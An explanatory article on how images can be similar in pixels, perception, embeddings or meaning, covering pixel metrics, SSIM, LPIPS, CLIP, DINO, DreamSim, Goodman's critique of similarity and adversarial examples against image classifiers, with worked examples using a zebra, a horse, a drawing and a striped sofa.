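# How concept-based explanations connect images that share meaning but look different

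## Four senses in which two images can be similar

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "zebra" or "sofa". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their outputs using a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why a network produced an output by reading those weights. Concept-based explanations instead account for an output in terms of properties and objects that people have words for, such as "striped" or "has a bed". They also group images. Two pictures that both score high on "striped" belong together, even if one shows an animal and the other a piece of furniture. Whether that grouping is a good one depends on what "similar" means, and the word covers at least four different relations between images.

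### From a grid of numbers to a class score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. TU Delft's lecture notes *Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2022), adapted from a Stanford course, use the example of a cat photo 248 pixels wide and 400 high. Each pixel has three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so the photo consists of 297,600 numbers. The classifier has to turn these into the single label "cat".

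A neural network does this in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. The list of numbers that an earlier layer produces is the image's embedding at that layer. Lecture slides from Western Washington University divide the task the same way, into one function that turns the image into a list of numbers and another that turns the list into a label. In the slides' simplest classifier, the list is just the greyscale pixels laid end to end. A neural network learns from its training examples how to compute a much more useful list.

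A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one axis per number, so geometry supplies ways to compare two of them. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the points:

$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores how far the points lie from the origin and measures only the angle between their directions:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

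Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It can disagree with Euclidean distance about which of two neighbours is nearer. For the list (1, 2), Euclidean distance puts (2, 1) closer than (2, 4), at 1.41 against 2.24. Cosine similarity puts (2, 4) closer, at 1 against 0.8, because it has the same proportions as (1, 2) at twice the strength. Rescaling every list to length 1 removes the disagreement, since the squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Direction matters for explanation because the final class scores are usually weighted sums of the last embedding, and a concept activation vector, a direction in embedding space that stands for one concept, relies on this.

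### Four pictures and four answers

Image A is a photo of a zebra standing in grass. Image B is a line drawing of a zebra. Image C is a photo of a brown horse in the same grass and pose as the zebra in A. Image D is a photo of a sofa upholstered in zebra stripes. Which of B, C and D is most similar to A?

Pixel-level similarity is computed by comparing the values of two images position by position or window by window. By this measure, C should be the closer match, because the grass fills the same part of both frames and the animals have nearly the same outline, while B is mostly white paper. But the measure can also match unrelated objects. TU Delft's notes show the results of ten searches for the nearest match in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny labelled pictures. The nearest match to a picture of a horse's head is a red car, presumably because both have a strong black background.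 The nearest picture shows the same kind of object in only about three of the ten searches.

Perceptual similarity is how alike two images look to people. The term also covers learned measures trained to predict how alike people will judge two images to be. Pixel distance has little to do with how alike pictures look, which the same notes illustrate with three pictures that are all at exactly the same pixel distance from an original. Perceptual similarity also differs from similarity in meaning. A zebra drawn in a few black strokes on white paper looks very little like a photograph of one in a field, but anyone who knows the animal recognises it in both.

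Embedding similarity is the closeness of two embeddings, measured by Euclidean distance or cosine, and it is specific to one layer of one network. A classifier trained only to tell animals from furniture doesn't need to separate zebras from horses, so it may place A and C at almost the same point, even though any viewer can see that only one of the animals has stripes. A second network trained to tell zebras from horses may place the same two photos far apart.

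The last sense is semantic similarity, which is closeness in what two images depict or mean, relative to a stated set of concepts. If the concept is the species, B is clearly the closest to A. A photo of empty savanna would be related to A in meaning but not semantically similar to it. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* makes the same distinction for words, with pairs such as car and wheel, or penguin and Antarctica.

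Researchers who build image search engines encountered these distinctions early. *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, 2000) reviewed some 200 works on searching collections by what the pictures contain. It separated literal similarity, which holds between pixels or simple features whatever the cause, from similarity as people perceive it and similarity by category. Two pictures with certain shades of blue in their upper parts are literally similar, and a program can use this to pick out outdoor scenes without any reference to the sky. The review attributed most of the disappointment with early systems to neglect of the "semantic gap", the mismatch between what software can extract from a picture's data and what the picture means to a particular person in a particular situation. Someone searching for images with similar meanings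 can therefore get only images with similar computed features.

Once someone writes down the concepts, the question about A becomes arithmetic. Give each image a 1 for every concept on the list that it shows and a 0 for every concept that it lacks. The cosine of two such lists is the number of concepts the images share, divided by the square root of the product of their separate counts. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026), a mathematical framework for comparing texts, contains this formula as its simplest case. With the 1s and 0s filled in by hand, the cosine similarities to A are:

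| Concepts on the list | B (drawing) | C (horse) | D (sofa) | Closest to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra, four-legged animal, striped | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | B |
| four-legged animal, grass, photograph | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | C |
| striped, photograph | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | D |
| all five of these concepts | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 | B and C tie |

Each of the three images ranks first under some list, and the longest list does not decide between them. The framework for texts can also remove from both texts whatever the reference text shares with a third, conditioning text, and compare what remains. The same method applies to images. If we take "grass" and "photograph" for granted and remove them from the five-concept list, the tie breaks in favour of the drawing, as in the table's top row.

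### Goodman's argument that similarity needs a respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970, reprinted in his *Problems and Projects*, 1972) that "A is similar to B" means nothing until we specify in what respect, and means hardly anything even then.

Goodman goes through the obvious definitions of similarity in turn. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, since any two things share some property. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties can't make one pair more alike than another, because every pair shares the same number. Goodman treats a property as nothing more than the class of things that have it, so any collection of things, however odd, makes a property. Four images form fifteen such classes. A and C belong together to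 exactly four of them: the pair itself, the two trios that contain both, and the full set. The same is true of A and B, and of A and D. In a universe of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

Similarity could be judged by counting only the properties that matter, or by weighting them. Goodman considered this and thought importance too unstable to rely on. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport luggage desk may notice a bag's colour and shape, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about its owner and destination. In another, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds something bright red. The colourless pair look most alike, but one contains water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red glass contains water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty person who knew this would group the red glass with the water.

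Naming the respect in which two images are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Saying that A and D are similar in being striped just means that both are striped. Goodman took this as a reason to distrust the notion of similarity in philosophy. It is more of an advantage for someone explaining a classifier, because they can check the claim "both are striped" against the pictures, which they can't do with "these two are similar."

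He also showed that every two members of a group can be alike without the whole group having anything in common. For example, if one disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red, any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, every image in a cluster can resemble every other without all of them sharing a single concept.

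Psychologists have taken the criticism seriously without giving up the notion of similarity. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity depends largely on the respects in which things are compared, and they report plenty of evidence that these respects vary. In one experiment they cite, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context was pets than when no context was given. Young children asked for "another wug" are more likely to choose an object of the same shape than when asked for "another one". These shifts are systematic, though, and on their account the act of comparing itself helps to fix the respects. If that is right, similarity can be flexible and still meaningful. It also differs from distance in an embedding, since the distance between two fixed points in a network's space doesn't change with the person comparing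 them or the purpose of the comparison.

Several computer-vision projects have tried to specify the respect in which images are similar. *Contextual Visual Similarity* (2016) has the user supply a picture, a second that resembles it and a third that resembles neither, then reweights the image features to fit that judgement. If A is the picture, D the match and C the misfit, the weights should move towards stripes. If the user swaps C and D, the intended respect is less clear, because A and C share an animal, a pose and a field of grass that D, the sofa, lacks. *Effectively Leveraging Attributes for Visual Similarity* (2021) uses words, which are more definite. It scores a pair of images on separate named attributes, such as the type of beak or tail in photos of birds, and learns how relevant each attribute is. It then combines the weighted scores into a number between 0 and 1. Goodman thought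 the choice of properties and their weights would never stay fixed, but this method at least records them so that someone can inspect them.

Whether two images share a verbal description depends on how detailed the description is. "An animal" fits A, B and C. "A striped animal" excludes the horse, and "a photo of a striped animal in grass" also excludes the drawing. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (2024) uses this to measure similarity. Two images count as more similar if telling them apart takes a more complex description, and any judgment of similarity is relative to a description length.

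### Heat maps, similar examples and concepts

Suppose a classifier has labelled A "zebra". A heat map can help explain why by colouring each part of the picture according to how strongly it affects the score. People often describe this as showing where the model looked. If the colour is concentrated on the animal's flank, the grass was probably not decisive. But the stripes, the curve of the body and the black-and-white contrast are all in that area, so the map cannot show which of them affected the score.

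An explanation by similar examples shows other images whose embeddings lie close to A's. The viewer learns which images the classifier treats as similar but has to guess what they have in common. If the explanation returns the sofa, stripes are a fair guess. If it returns the horse, the reason might be the grass, the pose or the kind of animal, and the viewer may settle on whichever comes to mind first. A concept explanation names the similarity by stating that A and D are both striped, but this requires someone to have thought of the word. If "striped" is not on the list of concepts, the explanation will connect the zebra to the sofa by a less fitting term or not at all. Even a word that is true of both images may have played no part in the classifier's output.

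The types of explanation can be combined. *Why do These Match?* (2019) describes SANE, a method for explaining models that judge whether two images match. It shows a heat map alongside one named attribute. To choose the attribute, SANE combines how confidently each candidate is predicted, how well the candidate's own map overlaps the heat map, and how often the candidate raises the model's output, which it estimates with concept activation vectors. This last factor is a single ranking for the whole model, so it is the same for every pair of images. For A and D, SANE could therefore pass over "striped" for an attribute that matters more on average across other pairs, even if stripes made these two match.

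## Where pixel-level distance misleads

Pixel-level distance depends only on how the values at each position differ between two images. It can therefore be large for two pictures of the same zebra and small for pictures of two different things.

### Three ways to compare pixels

The sum of absolute differences (SAD) ignores the sign of each difference and adds them all up. For two images x and y with n values each:

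$$\mathrm{SAD}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - y_i)^2$$

MSE equals the squared Euclidean distance divided by n, so for images of the same size the two produce the same ranking. Squaring gives large differences more weight. One difference of 0.8 and eight differences of 0.1 have the same SAD, but the large one adds 0.64 to the sum of squares and the eight small ones together add 0.08.

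Viewers often disagree with MSE about how badly a picture has deteriorated. In 2004 Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and two colleagues published the structural similarity index (SSIM), which they designed to match viewers' judgements better. It compares small windows of pixels, often 11 by 11, at the same place in both images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

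Here μ is the average brightness of a window and σ² is its variance, which measures contrast. The covariance σ_xy is positive if the two windows are bright in the same places, and negative if one is bright where the other is dark. The small constants C₁ and C₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for a whole image is the average over its windows. It is 1 for identical images and close to −1 for a pattern and its negative.

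SSIM falls less when the lighting changes than when the pattern changes. If every pixel in a window brightens by 0.1, raising the average from 0.5 to 0.6, the variances and covariance stay the same and SSIM falls only to 0.98. But SSIM still compares each window with the one at the same position in the other image.

### Stripes shifted by one pixel

A row of eight pixels from a zebra's flank might be 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, with 0 for black and 1 for white. If a small camera movement shifts the stripes by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Every pixel now differs from the original by 1, so the MSE is 1, the highest value possible on this scale. A uniform grey row, with 0.5 at every position, differs from the original by 0.5 everywhere, so its MSE is 0.25. By MSE, the grey row is therefore closer to the original than the same stripes shifted by one pixel.

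SSIM doesn't correct the ranking. If we treat the whole row as one window, the original and the shifted row have the same average (0.5) and the same variance (0.25), but their covariance is −0.25, which brings the score almost to −1. The grey row has no contrast, so its score is just above 0.

| Row compared with 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | SAD | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stripes, shifted by one pixel | 8 | 1.00 | −0.996 |
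| Uniform grey | 4 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Solid black | 4 | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| Same stripes, shifted by two pixels | 0 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

Moving the camera by a second pixel makes the match perfect again, because the pattern repeats. With wider stripes, the error grows more slowly as the camera moves. If each stripe is w pixels wide and the camera moves by s pixels, with s no larger than w, then a fraction s/w of the pixels switch between black and white, so the MSE is s/w. The blank grey row has an MSE of 0.25 whatever the stripe width, so it has the lower error once the shift exceeds a quarter of a stripe. For stripes 20 pixels wide, a shift of six pixels is enough.

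### The same meaning at a large distance

Moving the camera changes every pixel, as the Stanford course slides *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) point out. The slides list other changes that alter pixels without altering the subject, including new lighting, a cluttered background and an animal that bends or stretches. They also show three altered copies of a portrait, all at exactly the same pixel distance from the original. One is partly covered, one is tinted, and one is shifted by a single pixel. Most people would not notice the shift, but nobody could recover the covered parts from the picture. The slides state that classification by nearest pixel neighbour "is never used".

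Students still try it as an exercise on CIFAR-10. For each of the 10,000 test pictures, the program finds the training picture, out of 50,000, at the smallest pixel distance and copies its label. TU Delft's notes give an accuracy of 38.6% with SAD and 35.4% with Euclidean distance. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, people reach about 94%, and good neural networks reach about 95% according to the notes. Pixel distance therefore carries some information about what a picture shows, but much of it may come from the surroundings. The notes include a flat map of the collection that places pictures at a small pixel distance near each other. Neighbours on the map share a background or general colouring more than a subject, so a dog appears close to a frog because both are on white.

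The background also explains why the horse photo C comes out closer to the zebra photo A than the line drawing B does. Suppose that grass with a brightness of 0.4 fills 70% of A, and that the same part of B is white paper with a brightness of 1. Each of those pixels contributes a squared difference of 0.36, so the background alone gives A and B an MSE of about 0.25. The grass in C matches the grass in A, so even if every pixel of the horse differed from the zebra by 0.5, the MSE between A and C would be under 0.08. B would therefore be farther from A than C is, even if the drawn zebra matched the photographed one exactly.

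Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton gave an early demonstration that images can have similar embeddings in a network without having similar pixels. Their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, made neural networks the standard approach to image classification. For each of five test photographs, they found the six training photographs with the closest embeddings, measured by Euclidean distance between the 4,096 numbers in the last layer before the class scores. The matches mostly showed the same kind of thing as the test photograph but were generally not close to it in pixels. The dogs and elephants appeared in a variety of poses. Five examples are too few to show how often this happens, and the network had learned from labels that put those dogs and elephants in their classes.

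### A small distance with a different prediction or a different meaning

Research on the opposite error mostly uses a family of distances, the Lp-norms:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i-y_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is SAD, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean distance. Researchers also use the limiting cases L0, which counts how many values differ, and L∞, which is the largest single difference. An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows every pixel to change, but none by more than a tenth of the full range.

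Even in ordinary data, pictures of different things can be separated by small pixel-level distances. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Ian Goodfellow's slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) show the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST under several norms, leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. By L0, which counts the pixels that differ, the closest pair is a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 of the 784 pixels. By L1 it is a 7 and a 9. Under L0, L1 and L2, these different digits are closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself, although Goodfellow notes that L0 and L1 do better with other kinds of change.

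An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, state the usual definition. Let F be the classifier, x an image of class c, D a distance and ε a limit. The altered image x̂ is an adversarial example if

$$F(x) = c, \qquad F(\hat{x}) \neq c, \qquad D(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

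To see how such a small change can have so much effect, suppose that a simple classifier's score for "horse" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and that every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5. If we raise each value with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower each value with a negative weight by 0.01, each change raises the score by 0.005, and together they raise it by 15.4. If the 3,072 changes have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by less than 0.3. The MSE is 0.0001 in both cases. A neural network is more complicated, but over a small enough range it often behaves roughly like a weighted sum.

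In this example, the small pixel distance correctly reflects the shared meaning, since a viewer would see the same picture before and after. However, it does not guarantee that the classifier will treat the two pictures alike. This also causes a problem for counterfactual explanations, which identify a smallest change to an input that would change the classifier's output. A search for one can return an adversarial example with no difference that anyone could name.

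In an invariance-based adversarial example, a small edit changes what the picture shows but the prediction stays the same. For example, an added stroke turns a 7 into a 9, and the classifier still outputs 7. If people listed the concepts in each image, the two lists would differ, whereas they would be identical for an ordinary adversarial pair.

Defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make this second problem worse. A common defence trains the network to give the same output for every image within a distance ε of a training image, which is only correct if all those images show the same thing. With an L∞ limit of 0.4, the row of stripes can fade to 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and so on, but with a limit of 0.5 it can become uniform grey. A classifier whose output is constant within that larger limit has to give the blank row the same label as the stripes. Similarly, Goodfellow's 7 and 9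 are 3.21 apart in Euclidean distance, so the image halfway between them is about 1.6 from each. No classifier can label both digits correctly and keep its output constant within 1.7 of each, because the halfway image would need both labels.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested this with automated attacks on MNIST classifiers. Networks trained against ordinary adversarial examples were less robust to invariance-based ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also attacked networks that had a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within some distance of an image alters the output. Its algorithm produced digits within the permitted distance that a group of people labelled differently than the network did, and the hardened networks were more vulnerable than standard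 ones. The certificates were still valid for these digits, but they guaranteed that the output would stay the same when it should have changed.

Both papers used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks of the time had become strongly robust to these changes. Results on MNIST can therefore show that the problem exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is on other datasets. The problem arises when the permitted distance is large enough to include a picture of something else, and researchers may have to use much smaller distances for colour photographs. However, the 2020 paper argues that the same trade-off affects ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

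### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif and colleagues argue that a small distance under the Lp-norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity. For a given limit ε, it would be necessary if every pair of images that looks alike were within ε of each other, and sufficient if every pair within ε looked alike.

A pixel distance within ε can easily be made either necessary or sufficient for two images to share meaning. If ε is the largest possible distance, every pair qualifies, so the condition is necessary. If ε is zero, only identical images qualify, so it is sufficient. The argument therefore matters only if no limit in between makes the condition both necessary and sufficient.

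To argue that two images can look alike without being close in pixel distance, Sharif and colleagues use a dog and a horse from CIFAR-10 that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each picture, and the Euclidean distance was at least 15.83, out of a maximum of 55.43. A network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck. No participants judged whether the pictures looked alike, so readers have to judge this part of the argument by eye. Someone who saw the two horses side by side could probably detect the rotation, but the argument only requires them to be nearly the same picture, and hardly anyone would deny that they are.

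The evidence on sufficiency comes from three online studies with 399 people in the United States. One group saw the original images, another saw versions altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw versions altered to mislead people as well. All the altered versions stayed close to the originals. The researchers asked each person to choose one of ten labels, because asking how similar two images are would have been ambiguous. If one group sees a 4 and another sees a 9, the two versions can't look alike. For the digits, one of the researchers edited 75 images by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, the team held the distance from the original constant and used SSIM to steer the changes, keeping SSIM to the original high so that a picture stayed recognisable or low to make it harder to recognise.

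The table gives the share of answers that matched the true label:

| Distance and approximate limit | Images | Original | Altered to fool only the classifier | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 5% of pixels on average | MNIST digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digit result is strong. The hand edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, slightly fewer than the 4.90% that the automatic attack changed. Participants who saw the edited digits almost always gave a wrong answer and were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals, so they must have seen a different digit. The other two results are less clear. Participants who saw the misleading CIFAR-10 pictures reported lower confidence, about 3 on a five-point scale compared with more than 4 for the originals, which suggests that many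 of the pictures had become hard to read without coming to resemble something else. Such pictures would still look different from the originals. The L∞ limit was also loose, since even the images meant to fool only the classifier reduced people's accuracy from 91% to 79%.

The paper acknowledges that with a lower limit, a small distance might be enough to ensure that two pictures look alike. But lowering the limit wouldn't fix the measure, because it would exclude even more pairs that look alike. In the paper's CIFAR-10 data, the rotated pictures were at least 15.83 from their originals in Euclidean distance, while pictures at a distance of only 6 misled many participants. A limit low enough to exclude those misleading pictures would therefore also exclude the rotated ones.

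SSIM has the same problem. In examples from Sharif and colleagues, the horse and its shifted and rotated copy have an SSIM of 0.36, while photographs of two different animals reach 0.89. A portrait has an SSIM of 0.95 with a version showing another actor's face, but 0.87 with a noisy copy of itself, so ranking by SSIM would put the wrong person ahead of the right one.

Some fixes help with particular changes. A program can try many shifts and rotations and keep the best match. A variant of SSIM based on wavelets, which describe a picture as a sum of small waves, is much less sensitive to small movements. With either method, the shifted stripes would match closely. Neither would help much with the drawing of the zebra, because no shift or rotation turns ink lines on white paper into a photograph of an animal in grass.

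Sharif and colleagues show with a short logical argument that combining several measures doesn't automatically help either. If two images must pass two tests to count as similar, a pair that looks alike but fails one test is still excluded. If passing either test is enough, a pair that looks different but passes one is still included. Adding a test can therefore reduce one kind of error, but it may leave the other unchanged or increase it. Sharif and colleagues recommend checking such measures against people's judgements.

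### Where pixel measures give the right answer

Pixel measures work well when the two images come from the same source, line up exactly, and should have the same value at each position. Compression is the standard case. Someone who saves a photograph of a zebra at lower quality wants to know how much the saved version differs from the original, not whether it matches another photograph of the same zebra. SSIM is commonly used here because in many comparisons it has predicted viewers' ratings of quality better than MSE. Richard Dosselmann and Xue Dong Yang argued in 2009 that the gap is much smaller than people usually assume.

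A very small pixel distance is good evidence that two images are near-duplicates, such as the same photograph saved in two formats. But a large distance doesn't rule out a copy, because cropping a few columns from one edge shifts the rest of the image and can make the distance as large as between unrelated images.

To estimate movement, a video compression program takes a small block from one frame, slides it over the neighbouring frame, and computes the sum of absolute differences (SAD) between pixel values at each position. It uses the position with the lowest SAD as its estimate of where the block has moved, and then needs to store only the movement and any remaining differences. SAD suits this task because it is very fast to compute and because consecutive frames usually show the same objects in nearly the same light.

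MSE also makes sense for judging a reconstruction, such as a cleaned-up version of a noisy photograph, as long as the reconstruction should match the original at every position. But minimising MSE can blur details that are uncertain. Suppose a program has to restore the row of stripes and can't tell whether it begins with black or white. If it picks one pattern, the MSE will be 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. If it fills the row with grey, the MSE is always 0.25. A program that minimises MSE will therefore use grey, leaving a blurred patch where the zebra's stripes should be.

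Pixel distance can work well when images are simple and aligned, as with handwritten digits. Lecture slides from Columbia University report a test error of 3.09% for digit recognition by nearest neighbour with Euclidean distance, whereas the same method misclassifies nearly 65% of CIFAR-10 images. Digits have plain backgrounds and no colour or change of viewpoint, so most of the differences between two pictures come from the writing. Even on digits, replacing the pixel comparison with a distance based on shape reduces the error to below 1%.

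## What learned similarity measures capture and miss

A distance based on shape works for digits because its designers decided in advance which differences between images to ignore. Photographs can differ in too many harmless ways to list by hand, so researchers take their measures from neural networks that have already learned to ignore many of them. Some researchers then adjust these measures to fit people's judgements of similarity.

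### Comparing feature maps instead of pixels

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, compares two images using the outputs of a trained image classifier's intermediate layers. Each layer slides small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer with 64 filters therefore produces a list of 64 numbers for each position in the picture.

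To compare two images, a program runs both through the same network and rescales each position's list to length 1. It subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight for that filter, and squares and adds the results. It then averages over the positions and adds up the layers:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p} \sum_{k} \bigl(a_{lk}\,(f_{lpk}(x) - f_{lpk}(y))\bigr)^2$$

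Here f is the rescaled value of filter k at position p in layer l, N is the number of positions in the layer, and a is the filter's weight. A score of 0 means the two images produce the same feature maps. To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original.

The row of stripes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 shows why this helps. Suppose a layer has one filter that outputs 1 where dark changes to light and another that outputs 1 where light changes to dark. The first filter turns the row into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Networks usually follow such a step with pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group. Pooling in pairs leaves 1, 1, 1. For the row shifted by one pixel, the filter gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which pooling also reduces to 1, 1, 1. The second filter also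 gives the same result for both rows, so with weights of 1 their distance is 0. A uniform grey row has no edges, so both filters give zeros throughout, and its distance from the original stripes is 1. By mean squared error, the grey row was closer to the original stripes than the shifted row was.

With a real network, LPIPS tolerates movement less well. It still compares feature maps position by position, so it ignores only shifts that are small compared with the area that pooling covers. Later variants tolerate larger shifts. The score also depends on which classifier supplies the feature maps. In *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, a survey of ways to measure whether a transmitted message keeps its meaning, Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) add that a picture can have a low LPIPS distance from the original even though a small detail that matters for the task has changed. LPIPS also has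 no way to place a line drawing of a zebra close to a photograph of one, because their textures and edges differ almost everywhere.

### CLIP and DINO embeddings

Embedding the whole image avoids comparing images position by position. Researchers most often use the networks CLIP or DINO, both from 2021, and measure the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings. CLIP and DINO have different training objectives.

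OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web with their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training takes a batch of B images with their captions and computes a similarity s between every image and every caption. It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij})}$$

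The fraction is close to 1 when image i is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A drawing and a photograph of a zebra are both likely to have captions containing "zebra", so training moves both towards the same part of the space. Alec Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, tested it on black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLIP classified 60.2% of the sketches correctly, compared with 25.2% for a conventional classifier that had the same accuracy on ImageNet photographs (76.2%). The test matched images with class names rather than with other images, and CLIP may have had many sketches in its training data. The result is still good evidence that CLIP handles the change from photograph to drawing, unlike pixel distance and LPIPS.

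Mathilde Caron and colleagues trained DINO without captions or labels. They cropped and recoloured the same picture in several ways and trained the network to produce matching outputs, so it learns to ignore changes of framing, scale and colour. To classify ImageNet photographs, they compared each picture's embedding with those of labelled pictures and took a vote among the nearest. This method chose the right class from 1,000 for 78.3% of the photographs. Nearest neighbours by pixel distance are right less than 40% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

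Captions rarely mention exactly where things are in a picture, so training on them does little to make CLIP encode position. Tavakolian and colleagues warn that CLIP similarity can miss fine spatial detail. DINO is trained to match different crops of the same picture, but no crop of the zebra photograph looks like an ink drawing, so this training does not directly teach it to match the two.

### Fitting a measure to choices among three images

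DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu and colleagues published in 2023, adjusts embeddings such as these to fit people's judgments of similarity. The researchers used an image generator to make about 100,000 sets of three images. The images in each set show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. People chose which of two images in a set was more similar to the third, the reference, and the researchers kept only the roughly 20,000 sets on which the answers were unanimous.

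The distance d between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For each set, training minimises

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - (d_{\text{rejected}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\bigr)$$

where m is a margin of 0.05. If the chosen image is at a distance of 0.30 from the reference and the rejected one at 0.32, the gap is 0.02, the penalty is 0.03, and training moves the chosen image closer or the rejected one away. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the penalty is zero and the set has no further effect. Training changes only a small number of added weights, so most of what the original networks learned stays in place.

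On sets held back from training, DreamSim picked the same image as people about 96% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. These sets include changes of pose and layout, which LPIPS was never trained on. But everyone agreed on the answers to these sets without being told what to compare. The 96% figure therefore doesn't measure how well DreamSim does when the answer depends on which feature people compare, as with the zebra, the horse and the sofa.

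### Whether images that look alike also mean alike

The choice of similarity measure would matter much less if images that look alike reliably had similar meanings. *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet* (Deselaers and Ferrari, 2011) tested whether they do. It took semantic similarity from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy (a zebra is a kind of equine, which is a kind of animal). It measured visual similarity with features such as GIST, a short numerical summary of a scene's overall layout. *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) describes the result as a positive correlation and reports that a distance combining both kinds of similarity beat purely visual distances.

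Brust and Denzler then repeated the comparison with more measures, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They used five ways of reading semantic similarity off the WordNet hierarchy. One counts the steps d between two classes and converts them into a similarity of 1/(1 + d). Another takes each class together with everything above it and divides the number of shared entries by the number of entries in either list. In a simplified hierarchy, zebra might sit under equine, animal and thing, and sofa under seat, furniture and thing:

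| Pair | Steps | Similarity by steps | Similarity by shared entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and horse | 2 | 0.33 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Zebra and sofa | 6 | 0.14 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

By this definition, a photograph and a drawing of a zebra are identical in meaning, and stripes count for nothing.

For visual similarity they also used five measures: mean squared error, mean absolute difference, SSIM, GIST, and how often five trained networks confused the two classes. Apart from SSIM, they left out measures designed to match human judgement, because people may not separate appearance from meaning. For the first four, they compared every test image of one class with every test image of the other and averaged the results.

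The average semantic and average visual similarity had a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 would mean that both put all pairs of classes in the same order. Brust and Denzler's baseline, a measure that is 1 if the two classes are the same and 0 otherwise, reached 0.17. The small gap between the two figures is a poor guide to what the hierarchy adds. Only 100 of the 10,000 pairs consist of a class and itself, and a measure that singles out 1% of the pairs can't have a rank correlation much above 0.17 with anything that ranks the pairs without ties. A hierarchy whose classes had been shuffled at random is a better comparison. It showed no correlation with visual similarity, so the real hierarchy does predict something about appearance, though not much.

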